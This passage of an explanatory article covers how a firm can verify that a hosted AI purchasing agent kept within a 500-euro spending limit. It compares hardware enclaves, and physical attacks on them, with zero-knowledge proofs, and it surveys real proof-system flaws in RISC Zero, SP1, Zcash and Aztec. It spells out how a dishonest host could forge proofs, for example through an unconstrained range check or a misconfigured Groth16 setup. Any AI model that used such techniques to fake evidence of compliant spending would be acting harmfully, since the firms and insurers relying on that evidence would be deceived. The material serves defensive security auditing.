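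These certificates are only as trustworthy as the organisation that signs them. *TEE Anchor* excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines from its threat model, so it does not protect against that organisation's staff. If the service company certifies its own servers, the firm learns only that the machine belongs to the company it was trying not to trust. The signer therefore has to be independent of whoever runs the agent.

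Cloud companies offer different amounts of this evidence. Microsoft's Azure signs a statement that a virtual machine is running in Azure, although the underlying hardware report covers Microsoft's software, not the customer's. Google had no such signature for ordinary TDX or SEV-SNP machines when the Ritual employee wrote, but was reportedly working on one. Amazon's Nitro enclaves don't use hardware memory encryption of this kind, and only Amazon signs their reports, so the firm has to trust Amazon.

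### Stronger memory protection and detection

Cryptographic integrity is worth having on TDX, but it doesn't help a firm whose host is the attacker and controls the virtual machine from the start. It is also a server setting, so a firm that requires it needs evidence that the host turned it on. Nor can an authentication code guarantee that data is current, since old data comes with a matching old code.

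Interposers are getting harder to detect. The passive devices used on DDR5 had to slow the memory down, which an alert operator might notice, but DDRop runs at full speed. A test at random moments during a run might catch a device that, like Battering RAM, stays inactive at start-up. However, DDRop also suppresses the memory module's error signal, so the test could not rely on the server's normal fault reporting. Any test that runs in the BIOS would also depend on the host.

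A lasting fix requires new processors that encrypt the same data differently each time it is written and check that data read from memory is current, across a terabyte of memory and at an acceptable speed. Chuang and colleagues say this needs further research, and expect interposers to remain useful to attackers for the foreseeable future.

For some computations, the firm can avoid relying on one machine by having several independent operators run the same work and comparing the results. One honest operator is enough to expose a false answer. The firm can't do this with a payment, which should happen only once, and a language model may give different answers even on machines run by honest operators.

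### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's criticism

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights organisation, addressed enclaves in September 2026 because messaging apps now send some messages to AI models on company servers. End-to-end encryption helps give users a mathematical guarantee that the company carrying their messages can't read them. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) doubt that enclaves on a company's server can keep messages private from the company in the same way. They are less concerned about AI that runs entirely on the user's device. In *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, dkg calls the foundations of confidential cloud computing shaky, especially against an adversary as powerful as Meta.

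The strongest reply compares enclaves with ordinary servers rather than with mathematical guarantees. The Ritual employee quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, conceding that no security layer is bulletproof and that removing the host from the trust boundary is a bad threat model. She sees enclaves as a way to make taking customers' data too expensive, since one whistleblower could destroy a business worth billions. On an ordinary server, an administrator can read everything without special equipment, perhaps unnoticed. Companies can also add their own protections. According to aggregoctt's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, Meta said that WhatsApp's design would stop TEE.fail attackers from impersonating its servers, though it didn't dispute that they could extract secrets from the AMD enclave.

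This reply works well for a company like Meta, which has thousands of employees, a reputation to lose and outsiders who audit its systems. It is much weaker for the service company that runs the purchasing agent. If a small operator has its own server room, one person willing to open a server can be enough for an attack, and there may be no colleague in a position to report it.

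## How a zero-knowledge proof vouches for a computation

The attacks in the last two sections worked because the firm relied on something in the host's machine, either a secret key or the isolation of the enclave's memory. A zero-knowledge proof relies on neither. Even if the service company owns the server, rewrites its firmware and taps its memory, the verifier will reject a proof of a false statement, provided the proof system is sound and its developers implemented it correctly.

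The prover, here the service company, makes the proof. It first agrees with the verifier on what to prove. *Towards Fuzzing Zero-Knowledge Proof Circuits* (Chaliasos, Al-Fath and Donaldson, 2025) describes this as a relation between a public input, which the verifier knows, and a witness, which the prover computes. For the firm's insurer, the public input is the hash of the trace and the limit of 500 euros. The witness is the trace and every intermediate value computed in checking it. The relation holds if the trace has that hash and its payments total no more than 500 euros.

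### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

A proof system is complete if an honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true statement. Without completeness, the service company might handle an order correctly and still be unable to prove it.

Soundness means that nobody can make the verifier accept a false statement, except with negligible probability. The insurer needs slightly more, because the statement "a trace with this hash and a total of at most 500 euros exists" is almost certainly true even when the host overspent. A hash function maps an unlimited number of inputs to strings of fixed length, so some trace with small payments almost certainly produces the same hash, although nobody could find it. The insurer wants to know that the prover actually has such a trace. Russinovich and colleagues call this stronger guarantee knowledge soundness, which means that anyone who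 can produce an accepted proof must know a valid witness.

Zero knowledge means the verifier learns nothing from the proof except that the statement is true. The insurer's proof needs this property because the offers and suppliers' names are private. The firm already has the trace, so it needs only soundness and a proof that is quick to check. *ZKP Security Tools and Verification* (Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues, 2026) notes that people call such proofs "zero-knowledge" even when they hide nothing.

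### The spending limit as equations

A proof system works on polynomial equations, not programs, so someone has to translate the rule into constraints, which are equations that a run must satisfy. Addition is easy to translate because c = a + b becomes a + b − c = 0.

The numbers in these equations belong to a finite field. The simplest kind is the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a large prime and results of p or more wrap around, like hours on a clock. Every number except 0 has an inverse, so division works too.

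The rule "price at most 500" is harder, because it is not an equation, and "at most" means little when the numbers run in a circle. The usual solution is to introduce a new value:

r = 500 − price

The prover then has to show that r lies in a small range starting at zero. A price of 420 gives r = 80, but a price of 700 gives r = −200, which in the field is p − 200, far outside the range.

To show that r is small, the prover writes it in binary with nine digits, b₀ to b₈. Ten constraints are enough:

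- bᵢ(1 − bᵢ) = 0 for each of the nine digits, which forces each to be 0 or 1;
- r = b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + … + 256b₈.

For r = 80, the digits for 64 and 16 are 1 and the rest are 0. Nine binary digits can only represent numbers from 0 to 511, so no choice of digits gives p − 200.

These constraints still allow a negative price. If r is 505, it passes the test, and the price is −5, which the field represents as p − 5. A dishonest prover could enter this as a payment to lower a running total. The price therefore needs its own nine digits and ten constraints. When both numbers are at most 511, their sum is at most 1,022, which is much smaller than p. The equation r + price = 500 then cannot wrap around, so it holds in ordinary arithmetic and the price is between 0 and 500. The complete rule takes 21 constraints.

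A lookup is a shorter way to do the same thing. The prover shows that r and the price both appear in a public table of the numbers from 0 to 511. In *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs*, a survey of proof systems for the Ethereum blockchain, Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi and Taheri-Boshrooyeh (2025) calculate that splitting a 256-bit number into bytes takes 289 constraints with binary digits and 33 with lookups, although each lookup takes more computation to prove than a simple constraint.

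The spending rule is a small part of the insurer's proof. The constraints must also show that the price is the one in the hashed trace, so they have to include the hash function. Hash functions manipulate individual bits, which is awkward to express in field arithmetic. SHA3, a standard hash function, takes roughly 150,000 constraints in an early form of constraint system, according to the same survey. Extracting the price from the text of the trace takes further constraints.

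### A run as a table, and the table as polynomials

Suppose the agent paid the 420 euros in three parts. The prover records the adding-up in a table:

| Row | Total before (B) | Payment (P) | Total after (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 120 | 200 | 320 |
| 3 | 320 | 100 | 420 |

In every row, B + P must equal A. The first B must be 0, each later B must equal the A in the row above, and the last A must pass the test for the 500-euro limit.

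The verifier could check all this row by row, but a real table may have a million rows, and checking them would take about as long as repeating the computation. The prover instead turns each column into a polynomial, an expression such as 3 + 2x + 5x², whose degree is its highest power of x. For any three values there is exactly one polynomial of degree at most 2 that takes those values at x = 1, 2 and 3. For the three columns, these are:

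B(x) = 40x² − 40
P(x) = −90x² + 350x − 140
A(x) = −50x² + 350x − 180

Adding the first two gives the third, so B(x) + P(x) − A(x) is zero for every x, not just at the three rows.

Now suppose the last payment was 380 euros, which brings the real total to 700, but the host still claims 420. The first two rows are unchanged and the third is false. The payment column becomes P(x) = 50x² − 70x + 140, and the sum becomes:

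B(x) + P(x) − A(x) = 140(x − 1)(x − 2)

This is zero at the two true rows and nowhere else. At x = 10, for example, it is 10,080. One false row has made the equation fail almost everywhere, so the verifier can detect the error without looking at that row.

The rule that links neighbouring rows needs one more step because it holds only at the rows. In the honest table, B(x + 1) − A(x) equals 90(x − 1)(x − 2), which is zero at rows 1 and 2 but not elsewhere. To show that the expression is a multiple of (x − 1)(x − 2), the prover supplies the quotient, here 90, and the verifier tests whether the quotient times (x − 1)(x − 2) equals the expression. If a row started from the wrong total, the division would leave a remainder and no polynomial could serve as the quotient.

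### Why one random point is enough

The verifier now has to test whether two polynomials are equal. It picks a random number from the field, asks for the value of each polynomial at that number, and compares the two values.

Two different straight lines cross at most once. In general, two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points, because their difference is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d, which has at most d zeros. If the field has F elements, the chance that the two polynomials agree at a random point is therefore at most d/F, which is a case of the Schwartz–Zippel lemma. Verified zkEVM's *Formally Verified Arguments of Knowledge in Lean*, part of an effort to make proof systems checkable by computer, states the same bound as a theorem.

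For a table of about a million rows, d is about 2²⁰. With a field of about 2¹²⁸ elements, the chance that a false table passes is at most

2²⁰ / 2¹²⁸ = 2⁻¹⁰⁸

or about 3 in 10³³. Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi and Taheri-Boshrooyeh use a larger field, of about 2²⁵⁶ elements, and allow for constraints that multiply up to three columns together. They arrive at a chance below 2⁻²³⁴.

A smaller field gives a weaker bound. In a field of 2³¹ elements, the bound would be 2⁻¹¹, or about 1 in 2,000, so a host could keep trying until it succeeded. Systems that do their arithmetic in a field this small therefore draw the random point from a larger field that contains it.

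A real system has many constraints, which the verifier can test together. It sends the prover a random number, the prover combines the constraints into a weighted sum using powers of that number as the weights, and the verifier tests the sum. If any constraint fails, the errors are very unlikely to cancel out.

### Committing before the question

The prover has to fix its polynomials before it learns the random point. Otherwise, the host could choose a false A that matches B + P at that point.

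The prover does this with a polynomial commitment, a short string that binds the prover to one polynomial. It works like the commitment to a price list in the first section, except that the prover can later reveal the polynomial's value at a single point, with a short proof that the value is right, and keep the rest hidden.

One common way to build such a commitment uses only hash functions. The prover calculates the polynomial's value at many more points than the table has rows, hashes the values in pairs, hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains, which is the commitment. To reveal one value, the prover supplies it with the few hashes that link it to the commitment.

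This fixes a list of values, but a cheating prover could commit to a list that fits no low-degree polynomial, and the calculation above would not apply. A test called FRI guards against this. The prover splits its polynomial f into even and odd powers, writing f(x) = g(x²) + x·h(x²). The verifier sends a random number β, and the prover commits to g + βh, which has half the degree. If the original degree was below 2²⁰, twenty rounds reduce the polynomial to a constant. The verifier checks at a few random positions that each round followed from the one before. The chance that this test misses a cheat depends on how many positions the verifier checks, so the error of the whole system can be well above 2⁻¹⁰⁸.

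### Replacing the verifier's coin tosses

So far, the verifier has had to send random numbers, called challenges. That would be inconvenient for the firm, and the result would convince nobody else. If the firm showed the insurer a record of the exchange, the insurer could not tell whether the challenges were random or the firm and the host had staged it.

The Fiat–Shamir method removes the exchange by having the prover compute each challenge with a hash function H:

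cᵢ = H(com₁ ‖ com₂ ‖ … ‖ comᵢ)

Here com₁ to comᵢ are the commitments the prover has made so far. The hash should also cover the public statement. The prover cannot choose a convenient challenge because it must fix its commitments before it can compute their hash, and changing a commitment changes the challenge unpredictably. Anyone can recompute the challenges later, so the firm can pass the proof to its insurer or accountant.

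The host can still make a false table, compute the challenge, and start again with a slightly different table if the check fails. Each attempt has a 2⁻¹⁰⁸ chance of success, so the host would need about 2¹⁰⁸ attempts on average, which would take about ten million years at a trillion attempts a second. This estimate assumes that the hash function's outputs are as unpredictable as random numbers.

### Proving an ordinary program

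Developers can write constraints by hand in specialized languages such as Circom, but they have to keep the constraints consistent with the program that computes the witness. This is impractical for a large program that changes often. A zkVM is a virtual machine that runs an ordinary program and outputs a proof of the run. Its developers write constraints for a processor once, and those constraints work for any program compiled for that processor.

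Most zkVMs imitate a processor that follows RISC-V, a public standard for processor instructions. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The zkVM runs the program one instruction at a time and records every intermediate state, such as register values and memory contents, in a table. This table is also called an execution trace, but it is much more detailed than the agent's trace. The prover shows that the table satisfies the processor's constraints, and the verifier checks the proof without seeing the table or running the program.

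Takahashi, Jana and Yang (2026), in *Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs*, illustrate this with a program of three instructions that stores a 3, stores a 1 and adds them. One table holds the program and is public. A second, the processor's table, has a row for each instruction the processor executes, with its position in the program and the values involved. A third holds only additions, with a constraint a + b = c on each row. Lookups connect the tables by requiring each row of the processor's table to match a line of the program and each addition to appear in the table of additions.

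Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi and Taheri-Boshrooyeh point out that without the link to the program table, a prover could carry out a subtraction where the program has an addition. The subtraction would be correct and satisfy its constraints, but it would belong to a different program. The host could use this to subtract a payment from the total instead of adding it.

Even simple instructions take care, because 32-bit arithmetic wraps around at 2³² while field arithmetic wraps around at p. Many zkVMs therefore split each number into bytes and add them with carries, as in long addition. To add 200 to 420, for example, a zkVM splits 420 into 1 × 256 + 164. Adding 200 to the lower byte gives 364, which is 108 with a carry of 1, so the result is 2 × 256 + 108, or 620. The prover uses lookups to show that each piece is a byte.

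Memory needs constraints too, since each read must return the value most recently written at that address. The prover logs every read and write with its time, then makes a copy sorted by address and time. In the copy, each read directly follows the previous access to the same address, so a constraint on neighbouring rows can check that their values match. To show that the two logs have the same entries, the prover can encode each entry as a number and multiply together the terms (x − entry) for each log. The two products are the same polynomial exactly when the entries match, so the verifier can again test them at a random point.

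These constraints stop the DDRop trick of discarding a write so that an old spending total stays in memory. The log would contain a write of 400 followed by a read of 200 at the same address, so the host could not make a valid proof of that run.

The program can be quite large. *CosmicTurtle*, a prototype described in *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026), runs a C compiler of about 10,000 lines inside RISC Zero, a widely used zkVM, to prove that a compiled program came from given source code. Long runs produce tables too large to prove at once, so RISC Zero splits each run into segments and proves them separately, according to its *Proof System Overview*. Checking a proof is itself a computation, so a prover can make one short proof that it has checked many others.

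### What the verifier receives and checks

RISC Zero's *Receipts 101* calls the result of a run a receipt. A receipt consists of a journal, which contains the program's public outputs, and a seal, which is the proof. To check a receipt, the verifier also needs the image ID, a hash of the compiled program. As with an enclave's measurement, the firm must either build the program itself to obtain this value or get it from someone it trusts.

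RISC Zero's software checks that the seal is valid for this journal and image ID, and that the program ended successfully. If a spending program stops with an error because the total is above the limit, that run therefore cannot produce a receipt that passes.

The firm then has to read the journal. Like a measurement, the image ID does not cover a spending limit that the host supplies as an input. The developer should therefore either write the limit into the program or have the program copy it into the journal, where the firm can see it. The journal should also contain the order number, the hash of the trace and, to prevent replays, the firm's nonce.

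The proof is short however long the computation runs. For computations of one to sixteen million constraints, the survey of Ethereum systems gives proof sizes of about 128 to 192 bytes for Groth16, one of the most compact systems, and tens of kilobytes for systems that rely only on hash functions. Wen and colleagues say that a verifier can check a proof in milliseconds even if the computation took hours.

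A zkVM proves a computation on the inputs it is given. The agent's interactions with the outside world, such as the price search and the payment, happen elsewhere, and their results enter the program as data. The insurer's proof therefore covers a finished trace.

### What the prover's machine still has to protect

With RISC Zero, a verifier can detect whether a host tampered with a program running on its own machine. If the host changes the program, the seal will not match the expected image ID. If it interferes with the run, the table will break the constraints, and if it changes the output afterwards, the journal will not match the hash in the receipt. These checks also catch accidental faults such as a flipped bit, but they do not protect against an invented trace supplied as input.

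zkSecurity's *Introducing zkvmBlast* describes a test that relies on this. The company changes a zkVM's prover so that it corrupts one value during a run, for example the result of an addition, and passes the proof to an unmodified verifier. The verifier ought to reject it. If it accepts and the public outputs have changed, the testers have found a missing constraint.

The prover's machine does have to keep secrets. It needs the private inputs in readable form to make a proof, and Russinovich and colleagues point out that each prover must be trusted with all of them. The service company sees every offer and supplier's name even if the insurer sees none. If it sends the work to an outside company with faster computers, that company sees them too. An enclave is designed to let several parties each contribute private data that neither the host nor the other parties can see.

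Zero knowledge also depends on the prover's random numbers. The verifier sees the polynomials' values at a few points, and each value would reveal something about the table if the prover did not first mix random numbers into the polynomials. If those numbers are predictable, the proof is still sound, but it may leak the data it was meant to hide.

Russinovich and colleagues suggest protecting the private inputs by making the proof inside an enclave. Someone who broke the enclave with an attack such as TEE.fail could then read the firm's offers, but still could not prove that a trace totalling 700 euros was within the limit.

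## What a zero-knowledge proof still asks the verifier to trust

The guarantee in the last section holds only if the proof system is sound and its developers implemented it correctly. For a zkVM, Kolozyan and colleagues explain that soundness depends on the constraints, the cryptographic argument and the verifier program. The firm does not have to trust the host's proving software, because bugs or tampering there should only produce proofs that fail verification. The firm must trust everything else, including the compiler that turned the source code it read into the program whose execution the host proved.

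### Hard problems and quantum computers

Every practical proof system relies on the unproven assumption that some mathematical problem is hard. Systems built only from hash functions rely on the assumptions that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash and that the hash's outputs are unpredictable enough to replace the verifier's random numbers. Groth16 and the common forms of Plonk, another compact system, also rely on the assumption that certain problems about elliptic curves are hard.

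Anyone with a large enough quantum computer could solve the elliptic-curve problems and forge proofs that depend on them. No publicly known machine is large enough today. Hash-based systems are much less vulnerable, and longer hashes would restore most of the security they would lose. Enclaves are also vulnerable, because Intel and AMD sign attestation reports with elliptic-curve keys.

### Trusted setup

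Groth16 needs a trusted setup, a procedure that generates the public keys for proving and verifying from secret random numbers. Anyone who keeps those numbers can forge proofs. Developers therefore hold a ceremony in which many people each mix in a secret and then delete it. The setup is safe if at least one of them was honest.

The firm can see why the setup matters from the equation that a Groth16 verifier checks:

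e(A, B) = e(α, β) · e(L, γ) · e(C, δ)

The proof consists of the three points A, B and C. The verifier computes L from the public inputs, and α, β, γ and δ come from the setup. The function e, called a pairing, combines two elliptic-curve points so that e(L, γ) · e(−L, γ) = 1. If a developer skips the step that gives δ its own secret value and leaves it equal to γ, the host can submit A = α, B = β and C = −L, all of which it can get from public data. The equation then holds for any public inputs, so the verifier would accept a false proof that a trace totalling 700 euros is within the limit.

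Groth16 needs a new ceremony for each set of constraints, while the common forms of Plonk can reuse one ceremony for many sets. Proof systems based only on hashes need no ceremony. Some zkVMs prove the run with a hash-based system and then compress the result into a Groth16 proof, so a verifier that accepts the compressed proof must trust the Groth16 ceremony.

### Security levels and an unproven conjecture

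Developers state a proof system's security in bits. At n bits, an attacker needs about 2ⁿ attempts to forge a proof. For hash-based systems, the number of bits depends largely on how many positions the verifier checks in the FRI test from the last section.

Suppose the prover calculates each polynomial at twice as many points as the table has rows. Mathematicians have proved that each position the verifier checks cuts a cheat's chance of escaping by a factor of about √2. Many developers instead relied on a conjecture, part of the research on "proximity gaps", that the factor is about 2. With 100 positions, the difference is large:

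| Basis of the estimate | Chance that a cheat escapes | Security from this test |
|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 100 bits |
| Proof | 2⁻⁵⁰ | 50 bits |

At the trillion attempts a second assumed in the last section, 2⁵⁰ attempts would take about 19 minutes. Nobody has ruled out such an attack, but the proof does not show that one exists.

In November 2025, several papers disproved the strongest form of the conjecture by showing that it fails very close to the theoretical limit. They did not change the proven figure, disprove weaker forms of the conjecture, or provide a practical way to forge proofs. A firm comparing products should still ask whether a claimed 100 bits is proven or conjectured. In this example, checking 200 positions would give 100 proven bits but make the proof longer.

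### Breaking the spending rule

Most flaws that researchers have found in practice are simpler than this. A circuit is a set of constraints for a particular computation, and it is under-constrained if it accepts values that the computation could never produce.

The spending rule in the last section introduced r = 500 − price and then used binary digits to show that r and the price were both small. Suppose the developer writes the subtraction but forgets the digits. In a field of 2,147,483,647 elements, a price of 700 gives

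r = 500 − 700 = −200 = 2,147,483,447

and the one remaining constraint holds:

r + price = 2,147,483,447 + 700 = 2,147,484,147 = 500 (mod 2,147,483,647)

The host can therefore prove that 700 is "at most 500". Every price has an r that satisfies the equation, so the rule sets no limit. If the developer forgets only the digit check on r, the check that the price fits in nine binary digits still rejects 700 but accepts 511.

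Ordinary tests do not reveal the mistake, because an honest program rejects 700 before it makes a proof, and a price of 420 gives r = 80 with or without the digits. To find the mistake, a tester has to submit values that the honest program would never compute.

Kolozyan and colleagues collected 70 known flaws from software written in the circuit language Circom. The largest group, 22 flaws, was missing constraints on inputs. When the researchers isolated the faulty code, at least one of the six automated tools they ran caught 32 of the 70 flaws. Inside the original projects, where they could test 56 flaws, the tools caught only 11. The tools often crashed or ran out of time on larger code. The researchers did not measure false alarms.

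### Arguzz and the flaw in RISC Zero

All programs on a zkVM share its constraints, so one mistake affects every one of them. In Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis (2025), in *ARGUZZ*, the researchers describe a tool that tests zkVMs by imitating a dishonest prover:

1. Arguzz generates a small random calculation, such as the remainder when a is divided by b + c. It then rewrites it in an equivalent form, for example with c + 0 in place of c.
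2. It combines both versions in one program that outputs one value if the two results match and another if they differ.
3. It runs this program on the unmodified zkVM. A crash or a mismatch indicates a bug.
4. It runs the program again with a prover that it has altered to execute one instruction wrongly. The later instructions use the wrong value, so the record of the run is consistent except at that one place.
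5. If the program now outputs the "differ" value and the unmodified verifier accepts the proof, Arguzz has found a way to prove something false.

Combining the two versions gives the tool the right answer in advance. Without that answer, it could report a harmless change as a flaw, since changing 42 × 0 to 43 × 0 still gives zero. The tool also injects faults into the instructions it has tested least, because choosing at random would mostly select common ones.

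The team tested RISC Zero, Nexus, Jolt, SP1, OpenVM and Pico, and found a total of eleven bugs in the first three. Eight were completeness bugs, which stop an honest host from proving a correct run. The other three were soundness bugs, one in each of those three systems, and the team found them only through the deliberate faults.

The soundness bug in RISC Zero affected versions 2.0.0, 2.0.1 and 2.0.2. Because of a missing constraint, the system failed to distinguish the first operand from the second in instructions that use three registers, the processor's small storage slots. The team had the prover divide 7 by 7 and got an accepted proof that the remainder of 7 divided by 5 is 0. In RISC-V, comparing two registers is also a three-register instruction. If the spending program rejected a payment of 700 by checking whether the limit of 500 was less than 700, a dishonest host could presumably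 have made it compare 500 with 500 instead, and the payment would have passed.

RISC Zero's developers rated the bug as critical and paid a $50,000 bounty. They changed 43 files across two code repositories, issued a new release and moved all their clients to it. Earlier security audits had missed the bug.

Later tools, such as ZEBRA by Takahashi and colleagues, search more systematically. ZEBRA relies on the idea that, for a fixed program and input, correct constraints should allow exactly one table. If they allow none, an honest host cannot make a proof. If they allow two, such as one in which 3 + 1 is 4 and another in which it is 7, a dishonest host can choose the false one. Because ZEBRA works with ranges of values instead of single values, it can either produce a second valid table or certify that none exists for a limited range of inputs. Random testing cannot certify this. ZEBRA found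 11 previously unknown flaws across five zkVMs, including SP1 and Pico, and an existing random-testing tool found none of them. Developers had confirmed six of the flaws and fixed three. ZEBRA examines only the constraints, not the compiler or the verifier's code.

### SP1's flaws in checking proofs

SP1, a zkVM made by Succinct, has had several flaws in the software that checks proofs. Long runs depend heavily on this software because the prover checks the proofs of all the segments and then makes one proof that it did so, a step called recursion.

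LambdaClass' *Responsible disclosure of an exploit in Succinct's SP1 zkVM* describes the version 3 exploit, in which the company, working with 3MI Labs and Aligned, combined two flaws to generate false proofs. According to a GitLab advisory, one flaw concerned a yes-or-no value that marks a proof as covering a complete run. Parts of the recursive verifier did not constrain this value, although auditors had reviewed the code for version 3.0.0. A dishonest host that controlled the value might pass off part of a run as the whole, for instance by leaving out the last payment. Succinct had also found the flaw itself while preparing version 4.

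Succinct's *SP1 Security Update* announced that version 4, called Turbo, fixed three flaws. Succinct froze the routers to its existing verifier contracts on blockchains, and its proving network stopped supporting versions 2 and 3 in February 2025. Critics thought the company should have explained the problem sooner, and Blockworks' *Succinct’s SP1 bug sparks transparency debate in ZK security* calls its eventual openness belated.

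An older flaw shows how the Fiat–Shamir method can fail. Before version 3.0.0, SP1 computed one of its challenges without including a sum that the prover supplied, according to GitLab's *sp1 has insufficient observation of cumulative sum* (2024). The prover could therefore have chosen that sum after learning the challenge, though the advisory describes the danger as theoretical.

CVE-2026-40323 affected SP1 versions 6.0.0 to 6.0.2. A proof in these versions contains the height of each table. The recursive verifier used the heights both to check the prover's commitment and to evaluate the polynomials, but it took them from two separate places and never compared them. OSV's *SP1 V6 Recursion Circuit Row-Count Binding Gap* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, explains that a dishonest prover could commit to tables of one shape and evaluate tables of another. Since some tables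 describe the constraints themselves, the prover might even have misrepresented which rules applied. Nobody had demonstrated a full exploit, but the advisory warns users not to rely on that. Version 6.1.0 added the comparison. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-40323* (2026) lists an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that records no exploitation.

SP1's ordinary verifier, which runs outside a proof, did not have this flaw because it took both uses of the description from the same data. However, it had a different flaw. A proof could contain a block of data whose declared dimensions did not match its number of elements, so separate stages of the check could work on inconsistent inputs. EconoTimes' *SP1 6.8.1 Closes a Rust Verifier Flaw That Could Pass Invalid Proofs* (2026) reports that this affected versions 6.0.0 to 6.8.0 until a fix in October 2026. Succinct's own proving network,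 which accepted proofs from outside provers, was exposed, but proofs that SP1 had compressed to Groth16 or Plonk were not.

| System | Affected versions | What was missing | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISC Zero | 2.0.0 to 2.0.2 | A constraint separating two operands | A later release |
| SP1 | Before 4.0.0 | Constraints on the flag for a complete run | 4.0.0 |
| SP1, recursive verifier | 6.0.0 to 6.0.2 | A comparison of two descriptions of the tables | 6.1.0 |
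| SP1, ordinary verifier | 6.0.0 to 6.8.0 | A check on the declared size of data | 6.8.1 |

### What formal verification covered

Testing can find mistakes but cannot show that none remain. Formal verification aims to show this with a computer-checked mathematical proof about the software. In October 2025, Succinct and the security company Nethermind announced that they had used the proof assistant Lean to verify the core of SP1 Hypercube, the current design of SP1. The announcement covered 62 processor instructions.

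*On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026), an article for the Ethereum Foundation, examines what the two companies proved. Each theorem shows that if a single table row satisfies the constraints, and the machine's state before the instruction matches the values in that row, then the state afterwards is the one the official RISC-V model produces. This is a strong soundness result for a single step. Extending it to a whole run depends on the links between tables and on memory consistency, both of which the companies listed as assumptions.

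The companies' theorems also left gaps that the announcement did not mention. By Gunton's count, 51 of the 62 instructions had complete and correct proofs:

| Group | Claimed | Complete and correct |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and logic | 41 | 40 |
| Jumps, branches and related instructions | 10 | 7 |
| Memory | 11 | 4 |

The missing arithmetic proof was for SLTI, which tests whether a number is less than a constant, such as a program's spending limit. Because of a copying mistake, the theorem assumed that the same value was both 0 and 1. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean accepted a theorem that established nothing. The constraints were correct, and the intended theorem was easy to prove.

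Six of the seven instructions that load data from memory had unfinished proofs, and the seventh had no theorem. For four of the six, the developers had also written the wrong specification, comparing loads of two or four bytes with a load of one byte. A program would use an instruction such as the four-byte load to read its spending total. Gunton reported that the proofs did not rule out an error in the constraints for these instructions, but he did not report finding one.

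Gunton did find a real bug in JALR, an instruction that jumps to a calculated address. RISC-V requires the processor to add two numbers and then set the lowest bit of the result to zero, so a sum of 1001 becomes address 1000. SP1 skipped the last step and rejected any sum not divisible by four. The official RISC-V tests exposed the fault in version 6.0.2. The Lean theorem did not cover this case because it applied only to sums divisible by four. An honest host running an affected program could not have made a proof, but the bug did not let a dishonest host forge one. Gunton says the bug could allow denial of service, but notes that compilers almost never produce such addresses. Succinct fixed it in version 6.1.0.

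The same release also fixed CVE-2026-40323, the more dangerous flaw because it affected soundness. It was in the recursive verifier, which the Lean proofs did not cover. Kolozyan and colleagues find the same pattern across zkVMs, none of which has end-to-end formal verification. Researchers have concentrated on the constraints for individual instructions and left the lookups, memory checks and verifiers largely unproved. The last section relied on lookups to stop a host from subtracting where the program adds.

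### The compiler, libraries and the verifier's keys

Even with a perfect zkVM, the firm has to know that the proved program does what its source code appears to do. The image ID identifies the compiled program, so if a compiler error reversed the spending test, the proof would still be valid. Kolozyan and colleagues note that someone could verify the compiled instructions instead, so the firm would not have to trust the compiler. Enclaves have the same compiler problem.

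Many zkVMs also have precompiles, which are separate circuits for operations that would be slow to prove one instruction at a time. A program that hashes the trace would probably use one. Most precompiles remain unverified. When Nethermind tried to verify a hash circuit from Scroll, a blockchain project, it found a critical bug.

A library can also be at fault. Chaliasos and Pham (2026), in *AI meets Cryptography 2*, describe how their company's AI auditing tool found a critical flaw in a library for OpenVM, another zkVM. The library checked equations between pairings but did not properly test a helper value supplied by the prover, so a dishonest prover could make any such equation appear true. OpenVM's proof system correctly proved that the faulty library had run. Human reviewers confirmed the finding, and version 1.6.0 fixed the flaw.

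The firm also needs the right verifier program, with the right verification key and image ID. If it downloads these from the service company, the company can supply a verifier that accepts everything, or an image ID for a program that has no limit. The firm should build the verifier from published code or get it from a source independent of the host, as it gets AMD's root certificate from AMD.

### Thefts from live systems

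In June 2026, thieves stole from Aztec Connect, a retired service for private transactions on the Ethereum blockchain that relied on zero-knowledge proofs. They did not need a false proof. Halborn's *Explained* (2026) traces the theft of about $2.1 million to a contract that did not necessarily update balances using the same set of transactions it had verified. The firm would make a similar mistake if it checked a valid proof about one trace and then paid the bill for another.

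Hours later, a second attacker used the same flaw to take about $88,000, according to Rekt's *Aztec Connect* (2026). Four days after the first theft, someone took about $2.165 million from another retired Aztec product. The Block's *Aztec investigates $2 million exploit of deprecated payments product* reports that researchers thought the attacks were related. Aztec's developers had given up administrative control over the contracts, so they could not repair them.

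The worst known case of an under-constrained circuit in a live system was in Zcash, a digital currency that uses zero-knowledge proofs to hide amounts and participants. One rule in its Orchard pool failed to constrain the inputs to an elliptic-curve multiplication, so a false transaction could have a valid proof. The flaw existed from May 2022 until an emergency fix on 1 June 2026, and it may never have caused a theft. According to Bitcoinist's *Zcash Bug Could Have Minted Unlimited ZEC Undetected* (2026), Taylor Hornby, a security engineer, found it on 29 May with help from the AI model Opus 4.8. He then wrote a complete exploit that created unlimited counterfeit coins on a private test network.

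Nobody can tell from the blockchain whether somebody else had done so before, because the proofs hide the amounts and counterfeit coins would look like real ones. Shielded Labs, which hired Hornby, thinks it unlikely, because expert cryptographers had missed the flaw for years and the fix came within days. Crypto Valley Journal's *ZEC crash* (2026) reports that the currency's price fell from above $600 to below $350. It also notes that Orchard's proofs need no trusted setup, which did not prevent the flaw. In Schneier on Security's *Critical Zcash Vulnerability Found and Fixed* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier treats this fragility as a fundamental problem with blockchains.

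### How proof failures differ from enclave failures

An attacker can use either a flaw in a proof system or a stolen attestation key to give the firm false evidence that passes every check. The two differ in who can exploit them and what the firm can do afterwards.

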